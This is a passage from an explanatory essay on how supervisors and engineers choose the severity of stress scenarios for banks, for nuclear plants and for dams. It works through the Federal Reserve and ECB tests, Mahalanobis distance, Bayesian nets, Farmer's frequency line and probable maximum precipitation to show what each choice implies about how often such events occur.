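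The associations also described a "99%" shock to share prices, measured over a single month. About 1% of months would be worse, an average of 0.12 such months a year. If months are independent, the return period is only about eight years.

The scenario from this process led to $708 billion in modelled losses (Wolak, 2026, *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario*). All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital levels.

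### The final rules

The Board has since adopted the new framework, voting 6–1 on 30 September 2026 for changes that include asking the public to comment on scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are largely similar to the 2025 proposals, according to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The rules set the models for the 2027 test, and from 2028 the Board will average each bank's results over two years.

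Banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count towards a bank's result. If a bank would lose $5 billion from one shock and $8 billion from the other, its result reflects the $8 billion. Losses of $8 billion or more are rarer than losses of $5 billion or more, so adding a second shock either lowers the implied frequency of the loss that counts or leaves it unchanged.

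Michael Barr, a member of the Board, voted against the changes. He argued that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the system relying on one that lacked credibility. The Federal Reserve had acknowledged a related risk in its proposal, which is that banks that can predict the scenario may rearrange their investments to do well in it without becoming any safer. Such a bank's biggest losses would then come from events the scenario leaves out, so the scenario's frequency would be a poor guide to how often the bank would get into trouble.

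### Counting recessions

The severity index that Federal Reserve staff (Durdu, Edge and Schwindt) published in 2017 compares scenarios with past recessions, but it doesn't show how often such recessions happen, so we have to count them.

We can make a rough count from the unemployment figures. The monthly rate has reached 10% in three recessions since the Second World War, those of 1981–82, 2007–09 and 2020. The Board's scenarios use quarterly averages, and on that basis unemployment in the 2007–09 recession peaked just below 10%. Only the 2020 recession had a rise of 5.5 points or more by the Board's measure.

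| What counts as at least this bad | Recessions | Return period, 1946–2025 | Return period, 1976–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rate reaches 10% | 3 | 27 years | 17 years |
| Quarterly average reaches 10% | 2 | 40 years | 25 years |
| Rise of at least 5.5 points | 1 | 80 years | 50 years |

The same path of unemployment therefore has a return period of anywhere from 17 to 80 years. The last row is especially sensitive to how the rise in unemployment is measured. In the official monthly figures, unemployment rose 5.6 points, from 4.4% in the spring of 2007 to 10% in October 2009. Measuring from the lowest month to the highest would therefore add a second recession to that row and halve both of its return periods.

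How we treat 2020 matters just as much. Unemployment rose sharply that year because businesses closed during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve excludes the episode when it describes the usual rise in severe recessions. If we exclude it too, the return periods become 40 and 25 years in the first row and 80 and 50 years in the second, and the last row has no recessions by the Board's measure. The test is supposed to show whether banks can survive a severe recession, whatever its cause, which is a reason to include 2020, though one could argue that a pandemic is a different kind of event from a financial crisis.

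Statistical uncertainty widens the range further. If these recessions arrive independently at a steady rate, three in 80 years gives a 95% confidence interval for the return period of about 9 to 130 years. A single recession in 80 years gives an interval from about 14 years to more than 3,000, so "once in 80 years" is only a rough estimate.

All of this concerns only unemployment. No recession on the Board's list matches every part of the scenario, because share prices fell by no more than 48% in any of them. Even with no matches in 80 years, the frequency may be above zero. A recession with a return period of 27 years would have about a 5% chance of not occurring in that time, so we can be fairly confident that the true return period is longer than 27 years, but we can't tell from the data how much longer. Statistical tests of how plausible several shocks are in combination are meant to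 improve on this estimate.

Requiring every part of the scenario to match is too strict a test. In its proposal, the Board argues that no single scenario can cover everything, so the scenario has to be severe enough to prepare banks for other plausible events that would cause losses of a similar size. The scenario is one story that represents this wider class of events, and nobody can tell from the unemployment figures how often events in the class occur.

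The count still shows that 10% unemployment is well within the range of events a careful bank should expect to face eventually. It also shows why people disagree about the scenario's severity. They can call it moderate because three recessions reached 10%, or extreme because only a pandemic has brought a larger rise in unemployment, at least by the Board's measure.

### Harsher tests in good times

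The Federal Reserve expects to make its scenarios more severe during economic expansions or after asset prices have risen, a policy called countercyclical. The guides produce part of this effect automatically, because reaching the 10% minimum for unemployment takes a 3-point rise from 7% but a 5.5-point rise from 4.5%. By the Board's measure, three recessions between 1976 and 2025 raised unemployment by at least 3 points, and one raised it by at least 5.5. The return period of the required rise therefore increases from about 17 years to 50 as starting unemployment falls from 7% to 4.5%.

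On this reading, the Board tests banks against rarer events in good times. This assumes that a crisis of a given severity is always equally likely. The Board thinks that severe crises become more likely in a boom, because banks take more risk during long expansions and good results hide the danger. If so, a supervisor has to make the scenario more severe to keep its implied frequency constant.

Suppose the invented lender's losses follow a power law with α equal to 2, and its supervisor raises the loss in the scenario from £200 million to £230 million during a housing boom. If the curve stays fixed, this divides the scenario's implied frequency by 1.15², or about 1.3. But if the boom has made every large loss about a third more likely, the new scenario has roughly the same implied frequency as the old one had before the boom.

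The share-price guide shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. If an index starts the year at 100 and rises by 16%, the guide calls for a 58% fall, to about 49. If the index stays at 100 all year, the guide calls for a 50% fall, to 50. The low point is almost the same either way. It may be no less likely than before if the 16% rise was a bubble, but if companies really had become more valuable, it is less likely and the scenario has become more extreme.

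The Board also has a reason to adjust severity that doesn't depend on likelihood. If a test requires much more capital in the middle of a recession, banks may cut lending and make the recession worse. The Federal Reserve wants its scenarios to avoid adding to such effects, which economists call procyclical, so it may choose a smaller rise in unemployment when the economy is starting to recover. An outsider who saw only the milder scenario might conclude that the Board thought a severe shock had become less likely, when the Board wanted banks to keep lending. Analysts can still estimate how often a shock of the chosen size occurs, but that frequency is weaker evidence of what the Board believes.

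### What a first percentile says about frequency

The Bank of England has come closer to stating a number. In its 2024 test, it put key UK variables at the first percentile of what advanced economies have experienced, while calling its scenarios "severe but plausible". For growth or house prices, the first percentile marks the worst 1% of outcomes. (For unemployment, where high values are bad, the equivalent is the 99th percentile.)

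A 1% probability means "once in 100 years" only if each outcome covers one year. If 1% of months are this bad, as with the share-price shock above, the return period is about eight years. If each outcome covers a separate three-year period, the return period is 300 years.

Crises also last for a while, so we need to know how bad quarters cluster to convert a percentile into a frequency of crises. Suppose the data are quarterly and 1% of quarters are at least as bad as the scenario, an average of 0.04 such quarters a year. If a typical crisis contains four of them, there are 0.01 crises a year, or one in 100 years. If it contains eight, there is one in 200 years.

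Combining countries is attractive because one country has had too few severe crises to show how often they occur. Twenty countries over 50 years provide 1,000 country-years, so the worst 1% is ten country-years. But crises spread across borders. If all ten came from a single global crisis that hit half the countries, the best estimate for any one country would still be 1% a year, but it would rest on one event instead of ten. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.03% to 5.6% a year, compared with about 0.5% to 1.8% for ten independent events.

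The other countries may also be a poor guide to the UK. A small economy that depends on one industry may have deeper recessions than the UK would, in which case a recession at the first percentile of the combined data has less than a 1% chance of occurring in the UK. If the UK is unusually exposed to banking crises, the chance is higher than 1%.

The percentile also applies to each variable separately. The probability that GDP, unemployment and house prices are all in their worst 1% at once would be 1% if they always got there together, and one in a million if they were independent. The actual probability is somewhere in between, probably much closer to 1%, since recessions tend to worsen all three.

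Even a perfectly measured percentile of past outcomes averages over good and bad times. If a supervisor used the same first-percentile shock every year, its long-run frequency would stay fixed, but the chance of it happening soon might be 3% at the end of a lending boom and 0.2% after banks had cut their risks. To keep that chance at 1% every year, the supervisor would have to make the scenario harsher in the boom and milder afterwards, which requires judging how likely a crisis is at the time.

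## Judging the plausibility of several shocks together

A stress scenario moves many variables at once, and two shocks can each be plausible while the pair is not. For example, the Federal Reserve first paired a jump in oil prices with much wider corporate bond spreads, then reduced the jump. Spreads that wide usually come with a slump, which reduces demand for oil. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, complained more generally in *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve's 2026 Global Market Shock Scenarios* (2025) that most of the proposed market shocks exceeded historical extremes and "do not coincide".

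Designers can also make a scenario less plausible by leaving a shock out. A scenario in which unemployment doubles while house prices stay on trend sounds milder than one in which house prices also fall, but it is less plausible. Designers can also miss a plausible combination of shocks. The Federal Reserve built its 2023 test around a recession, and *Do all roads lead to multi-scenario Fed stress tests?* (2023) reports criticism that the test gave too little weight to the risk of inflation staying high.

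### Measuring distance from the average

For a single variable, statisticians often measure how unusual a value is by counting standard deviations from the average. Mahalanobis distance does the same for several variables and allows for the correlations between them. If *x* and *y* are two shocks measured in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them, the distance *d* is given by

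*d*² = (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

With more variables, the formula is

*d* = √[(*r* − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*r* − μ)],

where *r* lists the values in the scenario, μ lists the averages and *C* is the matrix of variances and covariances. With two variables, all the points at a given distance form an ellipse, which is longest in the direction in which the variables usually move together.

Suppose that rises in unemployment and falls in house prices have a correlation of 0.7, and that a designer picks an unemployment shock of 2.33 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes are at least that bad. If she leaves house prices at their average, the scenario's distance is 3.26. If she also gives house prices a shock of 2.33, the distance drops to 2.52, so the scenario with two shocks is less unusual. The rule that adding a detail can't make a story more likely still holds, because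 "house prices stay at their average" is a detail too.

She gets the smallest distance, 2.33, with a house-price shock of 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.63, the average house-price shock in years when unemployment is that bad. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, showed more generally that, for a family of distributions that includes the normal, a designer who has fixed some of the variables makes the scenario most plausible by setting the others to their expected values given the fixed ones. Ten years earlier, Berkowitz had noted that risk managers commonly left the other variables unchanged.

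### Two shocks, each at its worst 1%

People who agree on a scenario's distance can still disagree about how often something "as extreme as this" happens. Take two normally distributed shocks, each at 2.33 standard deviations, and suppose that a standard deviation of either one costs the lender the same amount. "As extreme as this" could mean any of three things:

- **Outside the ellipse.** The combination is at least as far from the average, in any direction.
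- **Combined loss.** The two shocks together cost at least as much.
- **Both shocks.** Each shock is at least as bad as in the scenario.

| Correlation | Distance | Outside the ellipse | Combined loss | Both shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.52 | 4.1% | 0.58% | 0.27% |
| 0 | 3.29 | 0.45% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| −0.5 | 4.65 | 0.002% | 0.00016% | 0.000015% |

With zero correlation, the first definition gives a probability 45 times as high as the last. If each outcome covers a year, the three definitions give return periods of about 224, 2,000 and 10,000 years. The supervisor of the invented mortgage lender, who ignores anything rarer than once in 500 years, would accept the scenario on the first definition and reject it on the other two.

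The ellipse gives the highest figure because it also counts years when both variables do extremely well, or one does well and the other badly. For a capital test, the combined loss is again the natural measure.

The correlation matters even more than the definition. Changing it from 0.7 to −0.5 while keeping both shocks the same size makes an outcome outside the ellipse about 2,000 times less likely.

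### Searching for the worst loss

In their slides *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis* (2008), Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues complained that the International Monetary Fund asked for "exceptional but plausible" scenarios without clearly defining either word. Their 2009 method defines plausibility by Mahalanobis distance and measures severity separately, by the bank's expected profit. An analyst first estimates the averages, variances and correlations of the relevant variables from historical data. She then chooses a limit *k* on the distance, and a computer searches every combination within that limit for the one that leaves the bank with the lowest expected profit.

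They applied the method to a bank that lends €10,000 to each of 100 customers for a year, in either euros or Swiss francs. The customers are either riskier, with a 2% chance of default, or safer, with a 0.1% chance. Four variables drive the results: GDP, the euro interest rate, the franc interest rate and the exchange rate. For comparison, they tried a hand-picked scenario in which GDP falls by 3% and the other variables take their expected values given that fall. Its distance is 5.42, so they searched for the worst case within that distance.

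| Loans | Expected profit | Profit if GDP falls by 3% | Profit in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, riskier customers | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
| Francs, safer customers | €15,999 | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euros, riskier customers | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euros, safer customers | €16,000 | €15,811 | €15,626 |

A bank that tested its franc loans against the fall in GDP would conclude that they were very safe. In the worst case, the franc strengthens sharply, customers owe more in euros than they can pay, and the bank loses more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators require for these loans. By the method's measure, this scenario is at least as plausible as the fall in GDP.

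The method also shows how much of the loss occurs only when the shocks are combined. For the riskier franc loans with *k* set at 4, moving just the exchange rate to its worst-case value causes 65.3% of the loss. Moving just the franc interest rate causes 0.4%, and moving just GDP causes 0.1%. The remaining third occurs only when the variables move together.

The analyst still has to choose *k*, and her choice can determine the result. The worst case for the safer franc loans is a profit of €13,859 when *k* is 4 and a loss of €135,203 when *k* is 6. Breuer and colleagues took their value of *k*, 5.42, from the hand-picked scenario. This made the comparison fair but didn't show that 5.42 was the right limit for plausibility.

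For some portfolios, choosing *k* is equivalent to choosing a percentile of the loss distribution. If losses are proportional to the shocks and the shocks are normal, the worst loss within distance *k* is exactly *k* standard deviations above the average loss. Setting *k* at 2.33 then gives a loss that the bank should expect to exceed 1% of the time. This equivalence doesn't hold for the franc loans, because defaults rise much faster than the exchange rate once the franc has strengthened a lot.

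Earlier researchers had instead set the limit by probability, using an ellipsoid that contained, say, 95% of outcomes. This limit widens as variables are added, even if the portfolio stays the same. Two risk managers might model the same bonds, one with 150 variables and the other with 310 because she divides interest rates more finely. If the variables are normally distributed, the first needs a radius of 13.4 to capture 95% of outcomes and the second needs 18.8. The second manager therefore reports a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

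Breuer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the distance, but then the share of outcomes beyond the limit depends on the number of variables. About 1 outcome in 150,000 lies beyond 5.42 with four normal variables, compared with 8% of outcomes with 20. So a board can't tell how rare a scenario is just from knowing that it is "5.42 from the average".

### The European framework

*A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests* (2025), by Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues at the European Central Bank, tries several measures on the scenarios used to test banks across the EU. The simplest is an index based on past crises, adapted from the Federal Reserve staff's 2017 index. A variable scores 0 if it gets as bad as in the average mild episode and 100 if it matches the worst episode, with other values scored in proportion. If GDP fell by 2% in the average mild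 recession and 6% in the worst, a 5% fall would score 75.

The 2023 and 2025 scenarios are the harshest on this index. But averaging scores across variables doesn't test whether the shocks could plausibly occur together. A designer could take the worst value of each variable from a different crisis, and the scenario would score 100 even if that combination had never occurred.

The framework's divergence metric accounts for combinations of shocks. Figueres and colleagues built a statistical model of eight variables in each euro-area country, including GDP, unemployment, house prices and share prices. Random shocks move these variables every quarter in the model, and the metric measures how far the distribution of those shocks has to shift to turn the official baseline forecast into the stress scenario. The metric expresses this shift as the bias of a coin, so 0.5 (a fair coin) means no shift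 and a value near 1 (a coin that almost always lands the same way up) means a large one.

The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2021 scenario slightly more, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario close to 0.90. Figueres and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a scenario that is "severe, but plausible". They support this by citing Antolín-Díaz and colleagues, who called a scenario scoring 0.83 unlikely but not completely implausible.

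A lower bound on this metric guards against scenarios that are too mild. Figueres and colleagues don't propose an upper bound, so their framework has no value at which a scenario becomes too implausible to use. They also use the metric to measure both severity and implausibility, reasoning that stress scenarios normally sit in the bad tail of the forecast. They describe the 2025 scenario as both more plausible and less severe than the 2023 one because it has a lower score. A high score therefore can't show that a scenario is both severe and plausible, since a higher score always indicates less plausibility.

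The metric is also hard to convert into a frequency. Eight variables over 12 quarters give 96 shocks. If the scenario changes only the average of each shock, and *d* is the overall size of the shift in standard deviations, the metric is

½ × [1 + √(1 − e^(−*d*²/96))].

Figueres and colleagues report that a single shock of 10 standard deviations gives a value of 0.90. Moving all 96 shocks by about one standard deviation each gives the same value. If the shocks are normally distributed, the chance of one particular shock reaching 10 standard deviations is less than 1 in 10²³. Yet about 37% of random outcomes lie at least as far from the average as these two scenarios, because 96 small deviations add up to a large distance. The two-shock example had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

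The third measure uses growth-at-risk, a method that forecasts how bad GDP growth could get rather than what it will be on average. Using data from 2000 to 2024, Figueres and colleagues estimated the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles of future growth given current growth and the level of financial stress. They calculated financial stress from each scenario's market shocks, then compared the scenario's GDP path with these percentiles. The 2023 and 2025 paths both fell within the lower tail, which the researchers took as a sign that the scenarios were plausible.

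The 2025 scenario was more severe than the 2023 scenario on this measure, but less severe on the divergence metric. The 2023 scenario started from high financial stress, which made a wide range of bad outcomes possible, so a deep recession was less surprising. Another model, which allows for the build-up of debt, also ranked 2025 as more severe. When the economy has less debt, a recession of a given depth requires larger shocks.

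Growth-at-risk comes closer to what a supervisor needs to judge how likely a recession is now, but its percentiles are conditional on the financial stress in the scenario. Suppose stress this bad has a 2% chance of occurring in a given year, and GDP then has a 10% chance of falling as far as it does in the scenario. The chance of both is 0.2%, or once in 500 years, but growth-at-risk provides only the equivalent of the 10% and leaves the probability of the stress itself unestimated.

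### Testing the Federal Reserve's combinations

In *Severe but plausible – or not?* (2022), Gavell, Kulasekaran and Kritzman applied Mahalanobis distance to the Federal Reserve's scenarios. Under conventional assumptions, including normal distributions, they found the scenarios extremely implausible. They then looked for the smallest changes that would make the scenarios marginally plausible. *Enhanced Scenario Analysis* (2019), by Czasonis, Kritzman and colleagues, had already used the distance to estimate the probabilities of economic scenarios.

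Gavell and colleagues also reassessed the original scenarios using a distribution based on actual data instead of the normal distribution. This made the scenarios seem more plausible, and even more so when the data included the COVID-19 period. Their first result therefore depends as much on the assumption of a normal distribution as on the Federal Reserve's scenarios.

The shape of the tail matters most for extreme scenarios. Student's *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom is a common fat-tailed alternative to the normal distribution. Switching to it, with the standard deviation unchanged, raises the chance of a shock of at least 2.33 standard deviations only from 1% to 1.5%. But it raises the chance of a shock of at least 5.42 standard deviations, the size of the hand-picked fall in GDP, from about 1 in 34 million to 1 in 1,300. GDP in the euro area did fall by more than 3% in 2009,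 the year Breuer and colleagues published their article. Their method allows for fat tails and doesn't require converting the distance into a probability, but a reader who made the conversion with a normal distribution would have badly underestimated the chance of such a fall.

In *Evaluating Empirical Regularities in Variable Comovement in Stress Test Scenarios* (2025), Afanasyeva, Bassett and colleagues at the Federal Reserve averaged the scenarios from 2014 to 2025 and compared the result with the financial crisis of 2007–09. In both, unemployment followed almost the same path and commercial property prices fell by about 35%. Share prices fell by about 50% in the average scenario and about 40% in the crisis.

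They then estimated a statistical model on data from 1971 to 2019 and simulated a sudden rise in corporate bond spreads to about their 2007–09 peak. In the simulation, unemployment peaked at about 10.3% and share prices fell by 52%, close to the average scenario. They concluded that the combinations in the scenarios were well grounded in the data.

This is good evidence that the main parts of a typical scenario fit together, but it doesn't show how often such a crisis happens, because the staff chose the size of the initial shock to match one that had already happened. Averaging 12 years of scenarios also smooths out the unusual choices made in any one year, which critics are likely to object to. So the staff's finding is compatible with the first result of Gavell and colleagues. The variables may move together much as they do in a crisis, even if a crisis that large is very rare under a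 normal distribution.

Afanasyeva and colleagues found a median fall in commercial property prices of about 20% when they focused on periods of stress since 1971, but 37% when they used all the data from 1990 to 2019. They attribute the difference to property cycles, which last longer than business cycles, and to the greater weight of the 2007–09 crisis in the shorter sample. A designer who relied on the first estimate might reject a 37% fall as out of proportion to the other shocks, even though it would be normal by the second.

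### Stating the probabilities openly

Correlations also change during crises, so an analyst who estimates them from all years together may get a figure that fits neither calm years nor crises. Berkowitz's proposal deals with this by giving the crisis its own distribution, with its own correlations, and a stated probability. It can also cover several crises, so a risk manager might assign 1% to a housing crash and 0.5% to a currency crisis, leaving 98.5% for ordinary years. Berkowitz also suggested letting these probabilities change with recent market movements or the manager's own beliefs, though he warned that outsiders would find the model harder to review if she could change the probabilities at her discretion.

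He thought a strong advantage of this approach was that banks could check the combined model against later events, but this check is weak for rare crises. As with the lender's loss records, 50 years without a crisis would do little to help a bank decide whether the annual probability was 1% or 0.5%.

Rebonato doubts that data from past crises can show how plausible a combination of shocks is. In *How to Escape the Statistical Purgatory of Stress Testing* (2015), he argues that relationships between asset prices are fairly stable in normal times but change radically in turmoil, and that each crisis unfolds in its own way. He therefore uses data to model normal conditions and judgment about causes to model the crisis. In *A Bayesian Approach to Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis* (2010), he had already proposed combining risk managers' subjective probabilities with a simple causal structure.

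He recommends a Bayesian net, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. He argues that people find these conditional probabilities easier to judge. Someone may have no idea how likely she is to be hit by a car tomorrow, but can reasonably guess that, if she is hit, she has a 40% to 60% chance of going to hospital.

Suppose the invented lender's analysts judge that a credit crunch has a 2% chance of starting in a given year. If it does, they give unemployment a 30% chance of doubling, and if both happen, they give house prices a 40% chance of falling by 30%. The probability of the whole chain is

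0.02 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0024,

or about once in 420 years. Now suppose they aren't sure of any of these figures, and think the first could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, the second from 20% to 40% and the third from 25% to 55%. The return period could then be anything from about 110 to 2,000 years.

Rebonato accepts this kind of imprecision. He wants only an order of magnitude, which is enough for managers to decide whether to worry, and he recommends varying the inputs to see which matter. He finds that only a handful do in a realistic net. But the first probability in the chain isn't conditional on anything else in the net. In the lender's case, the 2% for a credit crunch is as hard to judge as the chance of being hit by a car, and any error in it carries through to the answer.

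This approach does at least allow for events that have never happened. Rebonato asks where in the data anyone could learn what would follow if Greece left the euro next Monday. Mahalanobis distance is no help here, because its averages and correlations come from years in which no country left. An analyst can enter a subjective probability instead, though there will be no record of similar events to check it against.

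*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to weight their scenarios by judgment and combine them into a full probability distribution. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board presented scenarios without probabilities, and separate forecasts that had probabilities but no explanation of what might cause a bad outcome.

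Adrian and colleagues propose a statistical way of connecting the two. They treat each scenario as a forecast with its own range of outcomes, and choose weights so that the scenarios together match an overall probability forecast as closely as possible. When they tried this on the Board's December 2018 scenarios, the scenarios covered most of the relevant risks and the weights made sense. The December 2007 scenarios included a credit crunch but still covered the risk of a deep recession poorly, and their weights changed sharply depending on which overall forecast the method had to match. Adrian and colleagues suggest treating a poor match as a reason to write better scenarios.

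## Cut-offs for events judged too unlikely to plan for

A bank supervisor chooses which bad event to test, but engineers who design reactors and dams and officials who plan for national emergencies also have to choose which bad events to leave out. When they call an event "not credible" or "not possible", they set a minimum frequency for the events they plan for. American nuclear regulators and dam engineers first described this minimum in words and later moved towards numbers. The UK government describes it in words.

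### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to tell the Atomic Energy Commission what radiation doses could result from the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident its engineers thought believable. Applicants made very different assumptions about how much radioactive material would escape, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing in 1975, and they proposed different limits on the acceptable dose. Mounfield writes in *Safety issues siting nuclear power plants* that "maximum credible accident" was a common phrase in the industry until the Chernobyl disaster, and that its meaning varied somewhat by type of reactor.

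Engineers could call an accident "credible" even if they thought it very unlikely. *Maximum credible accident GETR* (2013) reproduces part of a reactor safety evaluation from July 1965, whose writers thought the chance of an accident as bad as their maximum credible one was "extremely small". It would require at least two failures at once, in the cooling system and in the scram system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The engineers presumably thought worse accidents were even less likely, or impossible, but nobody can tell from the word "credible" how unlikely an accident had to be for them to exclude it.

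In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission replaced reactor applicants' own dose limits with standard ones. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history of early reactor licensing, gives the standard limits as 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. Applicants and regulators still had to judge which accidents were credible.

### Farmer's objection

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued in his 1967 paper *Siting Criteria—A New Approach* that there is no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. Ordinary failures may combine to cause an "incredible" accident, and a "credible" accident may be extremely improbable.

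Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once in 100 years, and its emergency shutdown system fails one time in 10,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, they coincide about once in a million years, and an engineer might call that incredible. But suppose a fire that disables both systems breaks out once in 20,000 years. The double failure is then about 50 times as likely, even though each system is as reliable as before. The engineer can't tell whether the accident is incredible without working out its frequency.

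Farmer proposed plotting every accident on a chart of frequency against the size of the radioactive release, and drawing a limit line across it. The line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer. Under this rule, a designer couldn't dismiss an accident just by calling it incredible.

If the slope were −1, every accident on the line would have the same expected release (frequency multiplied by size). *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, by Beninson and Lindell, discusses boundaries of this kind, which mark a risk as unacceptable when its expected harm exceeds a preset limit. Farmer's line was steeper, so it was stricter about large accidents than expected harm alone would justify.

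The method has a weakness. A designer whose accident lies just above the line could describe it as ten slightly different accidents, each a tenth as frequent, and all ten would fall below it. This is the difference between the probability of a story and the probability of a class, which also matters for bank scenarios. To avoid the problem, an analyst has to attach frequencies to ranges of releases. In the notation of a letter by Okrent (1975), *g*(*c*)d*c* is the number of events a year with a release between *c* and *c* + d*c*, and the expected total release a year is

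*R* = ∫ *c* *g*(*c*) d*c*.

An analyst who applies this formula to a line with a slope of −1.5 has to say what the line measures. For releases ranging from 1 to 10,000 units, those above 100 units contribute about 9% of the expected total if the line gives the frequency of releases of at least a given size, but about 91% if it gives *g*(*c*) itself. Two regulators could therefore adopt the same line and tolerate very different amounts of risk from large accidents.

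### A number for external hazards

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the AEC spent decades trying to estimate accident probabilities. Meanwhile, the AEC relied on a qualitative approach based on "design basis" accidents, those a plant must be able to withstand. The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, was the first full use of probabilistic risk assessment, according to the NRC.

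Regulators also set numerical cut-offs for some hazards from outside the plant, such as explosions at a nearby factory. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, which guides the staff who assess licence applications, applies the cut-off to the yearly probability that a hazard will cause radiation doses above the official guidelines. Suppose a gas explosion on a nearby railway has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and one such explosion in 20 would damage the plant badly enough to cause such doses. The cut-off would then apply to the combined probability of 1 in 2 million per year.

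Data on such rare events often don't exist. The NRC therefore accepts an estimate of about one in a million a year, if the applicant can also give reasonable qualitative arguments that the realistic figure is lower. The estimate is meant to err on the high side.

The NRC also tells reviewers to add up the probabilities of separate hazards. In its hypothetical example, a nearby industrial site, railways, roads and ships could each expose a plant to a damaging shock wave. The probability for each source is about 1 in 10 million a year, which a reviewer may judge acceptably low. The combined probability is about 1 in 2.5 million a year, and the reviewer may decide that the plant has to be designed to withstand a shock wave. If each hazard were only labelled "incredible", the reviewer would have no way to work out whether the combination was credible.

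Even with a numerical cut-off, the NRC tells its staff to use judgment about whether the overall risk from an event is acceptable. No one can check a figure of one in a million against experience, since 50 plants would have to run for 20,000 years to accumulate a million plant-years. In other guidance, the NRC defines "highly unlikely" as less than 1 in 100,000 per event per year, but warns that the figure indicates an order of magnitude and isn't a strict limit. But an applicant who claims that a hazard falls below the cut-off now has to produce an estimate that others can examine.

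### The heaviest possible rain

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams to withstand floods from "probable maximum precipitation", according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). The United States has more than 16,000 of these dams, and the failure of any one would probably kill people.

Probable maximum precipitation is usually defined in the United States as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible over a storm area of a given size, for a given duration, place and time of year. Despite its name, it is a physical limit, not a probability. If such a limit exists and engineers know what it is, anything worse has a frequency of zero. They could then choose a very severe event and exclude everything beyond it without judging how likely anything is. This would be an exception to the claim that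 a choice of severity implies a judgment of frequency.

The idea dates from the 1930s. In a 1939 report quoted by the National Academies, the US Weather Bureau said it was looking for the storm that no combination of weather conditions could exceed. It called the result "maximum possible precipitation". The hydrologist Robert Horton said that a small stream can't produce a major Mississippi flood for much the same reason that a hen can't lay an egg a yard wide.

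In the 1950s the Bureau replaced the term "maximum possible" with "probable maximum" because the estimates were so uncertain. It explained in 1960 that it had not intended to change the values. Engineers therefore had a standard with "probable" in its name although nobody had calculated a probability.

The traditional method has three main steps:

1. Meteorologists compile a catalogue of the heaviest storms on record.
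2. They decide which of those storms could have happened over the area the dam serves.
3. They scale up each storm's rainfall to allow for the wettest air that could have fed it.

Suppose a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air that held 50 mm of water, and air at that location could hold as much as 60 mm. Meteorologists multiply the rainfall by 60 ÷ 50 and get 480 mm. In mountains they also adjust for terrain.

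The second step matters most, and it relies on expert judgment. The National Academies report that engineers planning flood defences in Ohio considered a July 1916 storm in North Carolina that was much heavier than the others in their catalogue, but left it out because they believed such storms couldn't cross the mountains. In 1942, a storm in Pennsylvania dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours, as measured with a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States still depend on where meteorologists think that storm could have occurred.

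Meteorologists also chose not to combine every extreme. The Weather Bureau said in 1966 that the results would be "unrealistic" if it moved storms without limit and combined the maximum values of wind, moisture and everything else. A 1994 report describes holding other factors below their maximum to avoid an "unreasonable compounding of extremes". Some of these combinations may be physically impossible, but if meteorologists ruled out others because they seemed far-fetched, they were judging likelihood while claiming to calculate a physical limit. By 1986 the World Meteorological Organization was describing the estimates in terms of probability, as having "virtually no risk of being exceeded".

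The evidence also counts against treating these estimates as physical limits. Storms have exceeded some of them, and the committee found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. Estimates for the eastern United States rose by 10% to 30% between 1947 and 1978, while a later study of Colorado and New Mexico cut some by as much as 62%. Physical limits could hardly have moved that much, so the revisions reflect changes in the data and in the meteorologists' judgment.

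Some rules also allow dams that can't withstand the supposed maximum flood. Virginia requires high-hazard dams to withstand 90% of the probable maximum flood. *Stacking the Storms*, by Papa and Powers, quotes a definition of that flood as the "most severe flood considered possible" in a region. A dam that only just meets Virginia's rule could therefore fail in a flood that the state considers possible, and the state has decided to tolerate that chance, whatever it is.

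### Giving the rain a probability

The 2024 committee recommended changing the definition to a depth of rain "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded", for a stated area, duration and climate period. It did not specify that probability. The National Academies want federal agencies and states to work with the association of state dam officials on guidance about what probability society would accept. Public bodies would then have to say how much risk they are willing to accept, whereas under the old definition meteorologists decided what to exclude and presented that decision as a fact about the weather.

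The committee estimated that the chance of rain exceeding the existing estimates is very roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Dams built to what looks like one national standard may therefore differ in safety by a factor of about a thousand. Stating a probability also lets anyone work out what the standard means for the whole country. In the table, all 16,000 dams are assumed to have the same chance of facing more rain than they were built for.

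| Yearly chance at each dam | Expected number of dams a year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
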